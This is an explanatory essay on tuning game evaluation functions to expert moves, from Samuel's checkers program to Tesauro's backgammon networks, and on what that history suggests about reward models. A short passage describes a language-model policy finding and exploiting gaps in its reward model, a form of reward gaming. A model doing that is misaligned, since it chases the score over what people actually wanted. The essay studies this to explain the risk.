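# Tuning game evaluation functions to expert moves, and what the record predicts for reward models

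## Evaluation functions, expert moves and reward models

An evaluation function scores how good a board-game position is for one side, without looking ahead. Programs that play checkers, backgammon, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go have long relied on such functions, and from the 1960s on programmers tried to fit them to moves chosen by experts. Functions that agreed with more of the experts' moves often still misjudged positions, although programmers had hoped that a function that ranked moves as a master does would also judge positions as a master does.

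Language model developers have the same hope. They fit a scoring network, called a reward model, to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is similar enough to the older one that the record from games may offer some warnings.

### Scoring a chess position

Most handwritten chess evaluation functions descend from an illustrative formula in Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Each term multiplies a weight, measured in pawns, by the difference between White's count of a feature and Black's. A queen is worth nine, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. The king is worth 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts 0.5 from its side's score, and each legal move adds 0.1. Shannon left other terms out of the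 formula, including a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns in its way) and attacks on the squares around a king. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* page describes the same general form for handwritten functions, a weighted sum of features.

Three features are enough to see how the sum works. Take this function:

score = material − 3 × (exposed king) + 0.5 × (rook on an open file)

Suppose White is two pawns ahead and has a rook on an open file, but has lost the pawns that sheltered the king. Black has no rook on an open file, and its king is sheltered. With a bonus of 0.5 for the rook and a penalty of 3 for the exposed king, the score is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, or half a pawn in Black's favour. A penalty below 2.5 would put White ahead. These weights are invented for the example, and Shannon acknowledged that the 0.5 and 0.1 in the original formula were rough guesses. Shannon wrote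 in the paper's appendix that the proper values "should be determined by some experimental procedure".

### Looking ahead

A perfect evaluation function for chess would need only three values, for won, drawn and lost positions, and a program that had it could play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Nobody has such a function. A machine could in principle compute the values by playing every line to the end, but Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 lines, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

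A game program looks a limited distance ahead and estimates the value of the positions where it stops. Looking ahead is called search, and its depth is measured in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The positions where the search stops are leaf positions, and positions reached by different legal moves from the same position are siblings.

Shannon's smallest example is a 2-ply search. White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program applies the evaluation function to the nine resulting positions. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, which leaves White with +1 after one move, −7 after another and −6 after the last, so White plays the move worth +1. This procedure, minimax, extends to any depth. Modern programs skip most of the lines, but they still need an evaluation at the end of each line they search. The developers of Stockfish, one of the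 strongest chess programs, estimate that version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per ply at a depth of 50 ply.

Scoring the siblings right after White's first move would be simpler, but the scores can be misleading because the function counts only what is on the board at that moment. If White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, White appears to be nine pawns ahead for one ply. Shannon's remedy was to follow captures and checks until the position is quiet, and only then evaluate it.

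Search also requires more of the function than choosing between siblings does. It compares leaves from different branches, so their scores have to share a common scale. It explores bad moves as well as good ones, so many of its leaves look nothing like positions from masters' games. And because it picks the highest score, it tends to choose lines that the function overrates.

### Three ways to measure a function

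Programmers commonly use three measures to judge whether changing the weights has improved an evaluation function, and these can give conflicting results.

**Move agreement** is the share of test positions in which the program chooses the move the expert played. It is easy to compute because it needs only game records. Researchers who model ordinary players also use it, and *Chessformer* (2026) reports it on a test set of 884,049 positions from online games. The meaning of a high figure depends on whose moves the program is matching. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that Leela Chess Zero, a very strong neural-network program, matched human moves at most 46% of the time, and every version of Stockfish did worse. One strong version of Leela matched 40% whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that Maia, a network trained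 to imitate players at a given level, matched more than 50% of moves at the 1100 level, where Stockfish managed about 35%. Maia was better at predicting weak players' moves, including their mistakes. The gap narrows with experts' moves, since strong humans and strong programs more often choose the same move.

**Accuracy of the value** is whether the number itself is right. Nobody can look up the true value of most positions, so people check it statistically, by gathering many positions with the same score and seeing how often the favoured side went on to win. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo* page does this with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, passes through 50% when neither side is ahead and flattens out as the advantage grows. Stockfish's developers have tied their scale to results, so that +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning outright and 0.00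 means an almost certain draw. These meanings hold only for a stated opponent and speed of play, in their case Stockfish against itself.

**Playing strength** is how well the program scores in matches, usually given as an Elo rating. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the score of a match between the players. Most programmers ultimately care about this measure, but it is slow to measure precisely. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing result that amounts to only about 60 Elo points. They typically need tens of thousands of games to measure small differences between top programs. A match also tests the search and the evaluation function together, so the result alone cannot show which of them is causing a weakness.

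The Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* page warns that success on test positions does not necessarily mean strength in matches. In a recent example, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), a copy of a chess network that plays without search was trained further on puzzle solutions alone. Its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80% on 100,000 puzzles, and from about 60% to 68% on a harder set. But in 1,000 games against the original network it won 169 and lost 730, and it was about 258 Elo points weaker. Each puzzle has a winning move to find, while most positions in a game do not, which may be why the puzzle training carried over so badly to full games.

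The choice of measure is linked to the choice of training data. In comparison training, a term that goes back to Gerald Tesauro's backgammon networks of the late 1980s, the programmer adjusts the function until the position the expert chose scores higher than the alternatives. In outcome training, the programmer adjusts it to predict the result of the game. An expert's choice is informative, but it doesn't show how much better the chosen move was or whether the position was good to begin with. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that networks trained only on which move was best did worse than networks trained on the values of positions, with a comparable number of examples. The paper's main hypothesis is that the best-move data contain less information.

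### Reward models

Most requests to a language model have no final result like checkmate to learn from, so developers use people's choices instead. Labelers, usually paid contractors, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A network called the reward model learns to give each response a score that fits these choices. The developers then train the language model, called the policy in this role, to produce responses that score higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games, with labelers comparing clips one to two seconds long. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied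 it to instructions of many kinds. In the 2022 work, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To get from choices to scores, all three groups used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it the most common basis for training reward models. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of responses a and b, then

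P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

and the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is

loss = −log P(the response the labeler chose is preferred)

averaged over all the pairs. Say the network scores a at 1.5 and b at 0.5. The gap is 1, so P = 1/(1 + e^−1) = 0.73. If the labeler chose a, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeler chose b, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and training will pull the two scores together or reverse them. With a gap of 3 in favour of the chosen response, the loss is only 0.05 and there is little left to correct.

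Christiano and colleagues point out that a reward model's scores work like Elo ratings, with responses in place of players. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore fixed the zero point separately, by setting the average score of their labelers' own demonstrations to 0. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. The size of the gap depends on how consistently labelers prefer one response to the other. If they prefer a to b 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If they prefer a every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the data alone don't limit its size.

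The model also assumes that people's preferences are never circular, that a single number captures them, and that it makes no difference who is judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that practice often violates them. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models picked the preferred response in 72.4% of pairs judged by labelers whose choices were used in training, and in 69.6% of pairs judged by other labelers. This measure, pairwise accuracy, is the reward model's counterpart to move agreement.

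### Right about every move, wrong about the position

A small invented example shows how inaccurate an evaluation function can be while still agreeing with expert moves. Let *f* be the three-feature function above, which has a penalty of 3 for an exposed king, and let *g* be the same function with that penalty set to 0. The record contains three positions from expert games. Experts protect their kings, and no single move can expose White's king in any of the three positions.

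| Position | Move by White | Material | Open file | Exposed king | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert: rook to the open file | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Other: a waiting move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Expert: recaptures a knight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Other: rook to the open file | −3 | 1 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | Expert: takes a loose pawn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Other: rook to the open file | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

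Both functions rank the expert's move first every time, so their move agreement is 100%. They also have the same Bradley-Terry loss, because the exposed-king column is the same for both moves in each pair and cancels when the two scores are subtracted.

Suppose a program searches several ply ahead and compares two lines. One ends quietly, with White's rook on an open file, and both functions score it 0.5. In the other, White has won a pawn by exposing its own king, and Black has a mating attack that extends beyond the search depth. Here *f* gives 1 − 3 = −2 and *g* gives +1. A program using *f* plays the quiet line, but one using *g* takes the pawn and gets mated, and a thousand more records of the same kind would not have changed that.

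Adding a fourth position to the record helps, but it sets only a minimum for the exposed-king penalty *w*. Suppose that in this position the expert could have won a pawn by exposing the king but put the rook on the open file instead. To rank that choice correctly, the function needs 0.5 > 1 − *w*, so *w* must be more than 0.5. With a penalty of 0.6, the function agrees with all four expert moves but still scores the lost position at +0.4. If White could win a knight instead of a pawn, the score would be 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, and the program would expose its king. Under *f* the same position scores 0, so the program would not.

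A reward model can have gaps of this sort wherever its training pairs never differed in the feature that matters, and a policy trained to raise the score may find them much as a search does. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this by penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting model, partly to keep its summaries close to those the reward model had been trained on. Game programmers had by then been dealing with functions like *g* for decades, which raises the question of what they did about them and whether any of it applies to reward models.

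## The first programs fitted to book moves: checkers and chess, 1959 to 1985

Shannon had suggested finding the weights by experiment, and the first long series of such experiments was in checkers. By 1952 Arthur Samuel of IBM had a working checkers program, and by 1955 he had one that learned, which he showed on television in February 1956. The 1959 version scored a position with a weighted sum of features, much as Shannon's formula did for chess. Samuel listed 38 features besides the piece count. The program used 16 of them at a time and replaced those that seemed to matter least.

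### Learning from its own look-ahead

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel had his program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it would try something different.

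Alpha used search to correct its weights. It saved its score for a position, then compared it on its next turn with the score it got by looking ahead from the new position. If the score rose from +4 to +10, the first score was probably too low, so Alpha increased the weights of features that had counted in its favour and reduced the weights of those that had counted against it. If the score fell from +4 to −2, it did the opposite. The aim was for a position's score to match what a search would find several moves later.

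In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a fallacy in this argument. A function can be consistent and still useless. If it only counted the squares on the board, the earlier and later scores would always match. To prevent this, Samuel kept the term for piece advantage and didn't let the program alter it. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have become better and better at give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. Later self-play programs used the result of the game to tie their scores to winning.

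After 28 games, opponents called the program a better-than-average player, but its learning was erratic. At least 20 different features had held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. One cause was bad play by the opponent, which made Alpha's earlier scores look too low. Samuel's changes included making the corrections smaller when the score had risen. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. It played a good middle game, but its openings were weak and it had still not learned to win one standard ending with two kings against one.

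### Learning from book moves

Samuel also had records of games between masters, which checkers players call book games, but in 1959 he used them mainly as a test. The program played through a game, rated every legal move and counted how many it rated above and below the master's move. For a simpler version with four features, Samuel tried several sets of weights on book games and adopted the set that agreed best with the masters.

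Samuel used the book games as training data in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967). He had about 250,000 positions on magnetic tape, mostly from drawn games. Where one side had won, he used only the winner's moves. During training, the program needed little or no search, so it could process 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual play.

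At each position the program listed the legal moves and worked out the value of every feature after each one, following any captures until they ended. With nine legal moves and 27 features, this gave a table of nine rows and 27 columns, with one row marked as the book move. The program then took each feature separately and counted the rejected moves that had a lower value than the book move (L) and those that had a higher value (H). It added up these counts over all the positions and calculated

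C = (L − H) / (L + H)

C is +1 if the feature is always highest after the book move, −1 if it is always lowest, and 0 if it gives no guidance. Samuel tried several more complicated ways of counting, but this one worked best.

Take mobility, the number of squares a side can move to, in three invented positions:

| Position | Mobility after the book move | After the rejected moves | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
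| 1 | 7 | 5, 6, 7, 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4, 5, 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 6, 9 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are L = 6 and H = 2, so C = (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The tie in the first position counts toward neither total. Samuel used C as the feature's weight, so mobility would have a weight of 0.5 in the sum.

The program calculated separate weights for six phases of the game, defined by the number of pieces on the board. One feature recorded whether a side controlled its own back row when the opponent did not. Its weight was 0.33 in the first phase and 0.81 in the fifth, but was no longer among the 19 largest weights in the last phase.

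This method has some weaknesses. It counts how often a feature is higher after the book move but ignores by how much. It also weights each feature independently, so two features that measure nearly the same thing both get full weight. A feature that has the same value after every legal move adds nothing to L or H, however important it is. In the three-position chess example above, the exposed king would have had L = 0 and H = 0.

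Samuel saw signs that many weak features could together outweigh a good one. Using 15 features, the program played six games against R. W. Nealey, the US blind checkers champion, drawing five and losing one. A checkers analyst picked out its six worst moves, and Samuel had the program choose again in those positions. With 20 features it chose no better, but with only the ten largest it chose clearly better moves in two of the six positions. Samuel cautioned that the smaller set might have made worse mistakes elsewhere.

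### Tables instead of a sum

A weighted sum also assumes that a feature is worth the same whatever else is on the board. In chess, an exposed king is usually a liability while the opponent has a queen, but it can be an asset in an endgame without queens. A sum has to use one penalty for both cases, while a table with a separate entry for each combination of features can score them differently.

Samuel called such tables signature tables and credited the first successful version to Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. That version put features into groups of five and reduced each feature to three values: one side ahead, the other side ahead, or neither. A group then had 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, each with its own entry. The program looked up one entry per group and added the entries together.

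A single table for all the features would have been far too large, so Samuel arranged smaller tables in three levels. In one arrangement, 27 features fed nine tables of 105 entries each. Their outputs, each rounded to one of five values, fed three more tables, and a final table of 343 entries gave the score.

The program also set the entries by counting. Each time a rejected move led to a combination, the program added 1 to that entry's D count. Each time the book move led to it, the program added *n* to the entry's A count, where *n* was the number of rejected moves in that position. The entry's value was (A − D)/(A + D). For example, if a combination appeared once after a book move with four rejected alternatives, and twice after rejected moves, then A = 4, D = 2 and the value is 2/6 = 0.33.

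However, the tables needed far more data. Even after 100,000 book positions, some entries were empty. These gaps mattered because the search examined a great many positions that no master would have reached, although Samuel had at first found it reassuring that a combination missing from master games would seldom come up in play. The program played erratically until it had learned from a large number of games. Samuel filled the gaps with estimates from related entries, sometimes by assuming that a feature had the same effect everywhere, the assumption the tables were meant to avoid.

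### Better agreement, poor play

The tables matched book moves much better than the weighted sum did. Samuel measured both during the same training run, using the formula for C but counting a rejected move against the function if it scored at least as high as the book move. The program looked only one ply ahead unless there were captures to finish.

| Book moves analysed | C, signature tables | C, weighted sum |
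|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 5,446 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50,294 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 183,877 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The weighted sum stopped improving after about 50,000 moves. In the final results, the tables scored the book move above a rejected one in 74% of comparisons, and the weighted sum did so in 63%. These percentages are converted from the reported figures into pairwise accuracy, the measure used for reward models.

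The same tables ranked the book move first much less often. In a test on 895 moves, the book move scored higher than every alternative 38% of the time. In another 26%, exactly one other move scored as high or higher. Because positions often have two equally good moves, Samuel added the two figures and estimated that the program would make an acceptable move 64% of the time without looking ahead. This count is generous, because the other move could have been a blunder.

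Samuel stopped work on the weighted sum because of these results, which measured agreement with book moves rather than playing strength. Griffith's *A Comparison and Evaluation of Three Machine Learning Procedures* (1974) has the same limitation, because it also compared its checkers procedures by agreement with book moves.

Strong players could still beat the program. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games played by mail against a version that used the weighted sum, and drew one hurried game across the board. Several masters told Samuel that the program's main defect was that it never kept to a strategy. A good player who notices an advantage follows a fairly consistent policy for several moves, while the program treated each position as a new problem. Measuring agreement with book moves would not reveal this defect, because the measure scores each move separately.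 Samuel tried doubling the influence of the groups of features in which each side was strongest, to make the program more likely to pursue the same aims from move to move, but the results were disappointing and he dropped the idea.

Samuel was much harder on the tables in a later, unpublished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983). The 1967 paper had raised hopes that with more training the tables would be vastly superior to the weighted sum, but these hopes "were never realized". Despite the large gain in agreement with book moves, even players who were not masters found basic limitations in the program and led it into kinds of positions that it played very badly. Samuel didn't say which positions these were, so it isn't clear whether the missing table entries, the choice of features or the book moves caused this.

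### From checkers to chess

According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Thomas Nitsche first described this kind of fitting for chess, in *A Learning Chess Program* (1982). Nitsche compared the program's choice of move with a grandmaster's, measured the disagreement as an error, and looked for the weights that minimized the average squared error. Squaring makes a few large errors count for more than many small ones. Fitting the weights together divides the credit among overlapping features, which Samuel's separate counts could not do.

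Marsland (1985) extended the work by comparing several cost functions, the formulas that define how bad a disagreement is. Marsland noted that a chess program uses its weights to score leaf positions, but can also use them to decide which moves to search first. The order matters because once a program has found a good move, it can skip many of the replies to worse ones without changing its final choice. Samuel had calculated that in a game with eight moves per position, ideal ordering would let a program look ten plies ahead by scoring about 66,000 positions instead of about a billion. For move ordering, a good move only has to be near the top of the list.

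Marsland found that pushing the recommended move fairly high in the ranking worked well, but trying to force it above every alternative was counterproductive. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland later summarized this result in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance* (2005). They also noted that counting "correct" moves can mislead, because often no single move is clearly best.

Suppose a program gives White a bonus of 0.5 for putting a rook on an open file and 0.4 for putting a knight on a strong central square, but the two moves are equally good. The grandmaster happened to play the knight move. To rank it first, the program must raise the knight's bonus above 0.5 or cut the rook's below 0.4, and the new weight applies in every other position, including those where the old one was right. A cost function that does not penalize a second-place ranking leaves both weights unchanged, but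 it would still correct them if the knight move had ranked twentieth.

Samuel had relied in 1967 on such errors cancelling out over enough games, but they can do so only if experts choose between equal moves more or less at random. If most experts favour the knight move out of habit or fashion, the program will learn that preference as though it were a fact about the position.

Sacrifices cause a different problem. A checkers player may give up a piece for an advantage that wins it back several moves later, and Samuel thought the details of such positions varied so much that only looking ahead could evaluate them. An evaluation function that scores the position immediately after the move can rank the sacrifice first only by overvaluing other features to make up for the missing piece. It will then overvalue those features in positions where there is no sacrifice.

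By 1983 Samuel had come to think that recorded moves left out too much of what masters knew. Asking masters to justify their choices had not worked either, because the chosen move seldom won outright and was often just less bad than the others. In the epilogue Samuel proposed asking them what was wrong with the moves they had rejected. The answers would often be obvious, and most positions have many more bad moves than good ones to ask about.

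## Backgammon networks trained on an expert's choices, 1987 to 1991

Samuel wanted experts to explain what was wrong with the moves they rejected. Gerald Tesauro and Terrence Sejnowski collected a simpler version of that information for backgammon. Tesauro, a strong player, scored moves, including blunders, from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best, and he and Sejnowski trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. They described the network in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1987) and at greater length in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989).

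In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 pieces each in opposite directions along a track of 24 locations, then off the board. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece hits it, which sends it back to the start. Two or more pieces on the same location are safe and stop the opponent from landing there.

Backgammon has 21 different dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every extra ply of search multiplies the number of positions by about 400. Most backgammon programs looked only one or two plies ahead. Tesauro and Sejnowski's program scored each legal move and played the one with the highest score. It only had to rank the moves available in one position, so backgammon should have suited imitation better than chess did.

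### Scoring moves one at a time

The training set had 3,202 positions. About 1,250 came from textbooks, 1,000 from games in which Tesauro played both sides, and 800 from games involving the network, which had handled those positions badly. The researchers made up the other 150 or so to correct particular mistakes. For each move, the network received the board before and after it, along with eight calculated features, such as the chance that the opponent would hit a lone piece. The network rated the strength of the move rather than the value of the resulting position, because people find it very hard to put an absolute number on a position.

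Tesauro couldn't score every move. In one position with seven legal moves, he scored the best one, a fairly strong alternative and a horrible blunder, and left the other four blank. Without the blank moves, the network would have missed many kinds of position, so the researchers included some of them with random scores. Training skipped a blank move 75% of the time (92% after a roll of doubles) and otherwise gave it a score between −65 and +35. The average is slightly negative because a move that an expert doesn't mention is more likely to be bad than good.

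The invented scores helped. The researchers tested their networks against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program they considered the best on the market, and measured the networks' agreement with Tesauro's choices in 1,000 new positions.

| Network | Move agreement | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Best version | 54.0% | 59% |
| Half the training positions | 51.8% | 58% |
| Gammontool's features instead of the usual eight | 49.3% | 54% |
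| No hidden units | 48.5% | 50% |
| Blank moves left out | 49.9% | 45% |
| No calculated features | 48.8% | 41% |

Hidden units sit between a network's inputs and its output, and let it combine the inputs in complicated ways. Without them, the network calculates little more than a weighted sum of the inputs.

The last four networks agreed with Tesauro on between 48.5% and 49.9% of the 1,000 test positions, and chance alone could produce differences that small. Yet their win rates ranged from 41% to 54%. Move agreement would have been almost no help in choosing among these four, even though the program did nothing but choose moves. This measure counts a slightly inferior move and a disastrous one as the same error.

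### Diagnosing the blunders

Tesauro also played a 20-game match against one of the networks, which won 11 to 9. In nine of the games, the network made at least one potentially fatal mistake, comparable to dropping a piece in chess, but it won five of those nine through lucky rolls. Tesauro and Sejnowski estimated that it would win only 35% to 40% of its games against an expert over the long run.

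One mistake shows how the network's scores could go wrong. White was well behind in the race and could either hit a lone black piece or secure another point in its home board. Hitting was essential, since White was unlikely to get another chance and would almost certainly lose a straight race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored the hit 0.95 and the other move 0.98.

In most positions of this type there is nothing to hit, and securing the location is the right move. Many training examples gave that move a high score. The network scored each move without any information about the alternatives, so it could not directly detect when a normally excellent move was wrong because a better one was available.

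Giving the move a large negative score in this one position didn't work, because the other examples outweighed it. The researchers had to add about 20 hand-made positions in which White chooses between hitting and securing a good location. Such choices are so rare in ordinary play that the researchers didn't expect a random collection of positions to teach the principle. The choice of training positions mattered more than their number, since halving the training set had reduced performance very little.

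The network also tended to pile up pieces on locations it already held, especially one valuable location in White's home area, because of how the board was described to it. One of its inputs switched on whenever a move changed the number of pieces on a location and left at least two there. This happened both when a move secured a new location, which is often very good, and when it added a spare piece to an old one, which often isn't, so the network credited the second kind of move for the value of the first. Tesauro and Sejnowski gave the two cases separate inputs, and the piling stopped without any change to the expert's scores.

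The researchers sorted the remaining serious mistakes into five groups. Some had an obvious cause, such as a lack of examples from the stage when players remove their pieces from the board. In others, the network made a move that was often recommended in the training set, such as giving up an important location, but made it at the wrong time. The researchers thought a few dozen well-chosen positions would correct each group. They were less hopeful about subtler errors that depended on planning several turns ahead, which might take an impossibly large number of examples to correct.

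### Comparing two positions

In 1988 Tesauro, by then at IBM, tried a different way for a network to learn from an expert. The network in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* receives two positions that the player could move to. It learns to output 1 if the first is better and 0 if the second is. Tesauro trained it on 400 games in which he played both sides. The data recorded the move he preferred in each position, without scores or comments.

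Treating each rejected move as worse than the expert's choice removed the need for invented scores. It also compared each choice with the alternatives available at the time, so hitting when a hit was available no longer conflicted with securing a location when it wasn't. Equally good moves remained a problem, as they had been in chess.

A network that compares positions can give inconsistent results. It might rank position a above b when a comes first, but b above a when b comes first. It might also rank a above b, b above c, and c above a, which leaves no best move. Tesauro ruled out both problems by building the network from two halves.

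Each half of the network takes only one of the positions as input and reduces it to a single number. Both halves use the same weights, so a position gets the same number on either side. The final connections have opposite signs, so the network subtracts one number from the other. With the S-shaped output unit standard in such networks, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula again, with these numbers in place of a reward model's scores.

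Each half computes the same function, f. If f(a) = 1.2, f(b) = 0.4 and f(c) = −0.3, comparing a with b gives 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69 and swapping them gives 0.31, so a is preferred in either order. Preferences can't be circular because the three scores have an order. After training, the program can score each position with one half and play the move that leads to the highest score.

Tesauro divided the positions into five classes and trained a separate network for each. Bearing in means bringing the last pieces into the home area, and bearing off means removing them from the board. The older method, which scored moves individually, and comparison training used the same data. The table gives each method's agreement with Tesauro's choices.

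| Class of position | Individual scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing off | 82% | 83% |
| Bearing in | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bearing off | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bearing in | 60% | 66% |
| All others | 58% | 65% |

The last class was the largest and most important. Each class had only 200 test positions, so the rise from 58% to 65% means the network matched Tesauro in 130 positions instead of 116. Some of that gain could be luck, but the results in play also improved. Wins against Gammontool rose from 59% over 500 games to 64% over 2,000. Wins against Tesauro rose from an estimated 35% over 100 games to about 42% over 400. Tesauro and Sejnowski had predicted 65% and 45% if they could eliminate the older network's worst errors, and comparison training came close to both figures.

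It did so with about 300 weights per network instead of 8,000. The new networks had no hidden units because adding them brought no improvement, a result Tesauro could not explain. Their evaluation function was therefore a weighted sum, the form Shannon and Samuel had used.

The worst mistakes also became rarer and less severe. Tesauro wrote that the older network had made an atrocious blunder about once every other game and that an alarming share of these seemed random, though the two earlier papers had said that its mistakes were not random and fell into clear categories. The new network's mistakes were at least understandable. Tesauro thought that dropping the random scores might account for part of this improvement, so the comparisons may not be the only cause.

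Tesauro later trained networks on expert preferences from more than 15,000 positions, giving them only a plain description of the board. The best won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool, while a similar network that learned from the results of its own games won 66.2%. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro suggested that the expert-trained networks may have done worse because they had learned the experts' preference for blocking over racing, which often led to complicated positions that they couldn't evaluate properly.

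### What comparisons leave undetermined

Each half of the comparison network scores a position on its own, and Tesauro thought this score was an absolute evaluation. But training only constrains the differences between the scores of siblings, the positions that follow the same parent. Adding a constant c to the scores of all the siblings leaves those differences unchanged, because c cancels in (f(a) + c) − (f(b) + c). The constant can differ from parent to parent, as it can from prompt to prompt in a reward model. These constants never affect a program that only compares siblings, but they can affect one that searches further.

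In an invented example without dice, White can move to position P or position Q, and Black then has two replies to each. Scores are from White's side, so Black chooses the reply with the lower score. Functions A and B give the same scores, except that B adds 0.5 to both positions that follow Q.

| White's move | Black's reply | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|---|
| To P | p1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
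| To P | p2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| To Q | q1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| To Q | q2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Both functions predict that Black will choose p1 after P and q1 after Q. The gaps between siblings are also the same, 0.3 in the first pair and 0.7 in the second, so no set of comparisons between siblings could distinguish the functions. But under function A, P is worth 0.3 and Q is worth 0.1, so White moves to P, while under function B, Q is worth 0.6, so White moves to Q. If function A is correct, White loses 0.2 by following function B, even though B matches every expert choice.

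A real network can't give every parent an arbitrary constant, because it uses the same weights everywhere and the same position can arise from different parents. But a feature that has the same value in all the siblings can act as a constant, as the exposed king did in the chess example. An important one in backgammon is the number of steps a player still has to go, which helps determine who is winning the race. If White rolls a 6 and a 5 and can play both, White's pieces advance 11 steps in total whichever ones move, so the number of steps left is normally the same after every legal move. A function could therefore treat being behind in the race as an advantage and still rank White's moves correctly.

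In a network without hidden units, comparisons can't correct this. The opponent's distance from home gives a little more information, because a hit increases it. But a hit also changes other things, so its effect on the race is hard to isolate.

Tesauro's five separate networks raise the same issue on a larger scale. Their training does not give them a common zero, so a search that reached positions from two classes would compare scores that might not mean the same thing.

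Hans Berliner had run into a similar problem with BKG, a backgammon program with handwritten evaluation functions. BKG divided positions into classes, each with its own function. These functions ordered positions well within a class, but the program made poor decisions about moving between classes. It might keep a blockade, for example, even when it could move into a superior race. Berliner (1977), in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, described a solution. The program used each class's function to find the best move into that class, then estimated the expected result of the game after each of these moves, which is comparable across classes, and played the move with the highest estimate. In one position, a rough calculation gave White a 48% chance of winning after one move and 57% after another.

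Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the scores. Infinitely many functions rank a set of positions in the same order, so it is easier to find one that ranks moves correctly than one that gives every position its exact value. Applying the same order-preserving change to every position's score doesn't affect a minimax search either, because minimax only compares scores.

With dice, however, a search has to average over the possible rolls, and the averages depend on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose one move leads to a position worth 0.5 whatever the roll, while another leads to a position worth 0.9 on half the rolls and 0 on the rest. The averages are 0.5 and 0.45, so the first move is better. Squaring every score keeps the positions in the same order, but the averages become 0.25 and 0.405, so the second move now looks better.

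### The doubling cube

A backgammon program that plays with the doubling cube needs more than a ranking of moves, even if it never searches. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stakes. The opponent must either concede and pay the current stake or play on for twice as much. Berliner observed that these decisions take an understanding of the position, "not just the ability to discriminate the best move".

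Suppose the stake is 1 and the opponent has a probability q of winning. Refusing costs 1. Accepting has an expected result of

2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2

which is better than −1 if q is greater than 0.25. This simple version ignores wins that count double or triple and the value of the right to make the next double. Berliner used the same threshold from the other side. Once the player on roll has at least a 75% chance of winning, a double can force the opponent to resign.

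A comparison network may score the best available position at 1.7 in one game and 0.4 in another, but neither number is a probability of winning. The gap between the scores of the best two moves depends on how consistently the expert prefers one to the other, so it does not measure the chance of winning either. To turn the scores into probabilities of winning, the programmer needs other information, such as the results of games.

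Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, had a separate network for doubling decisions. Tesauro (1989) reported in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* that the program's networks learned from expert data and that it won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London. It was the first learning program to win a tournament.

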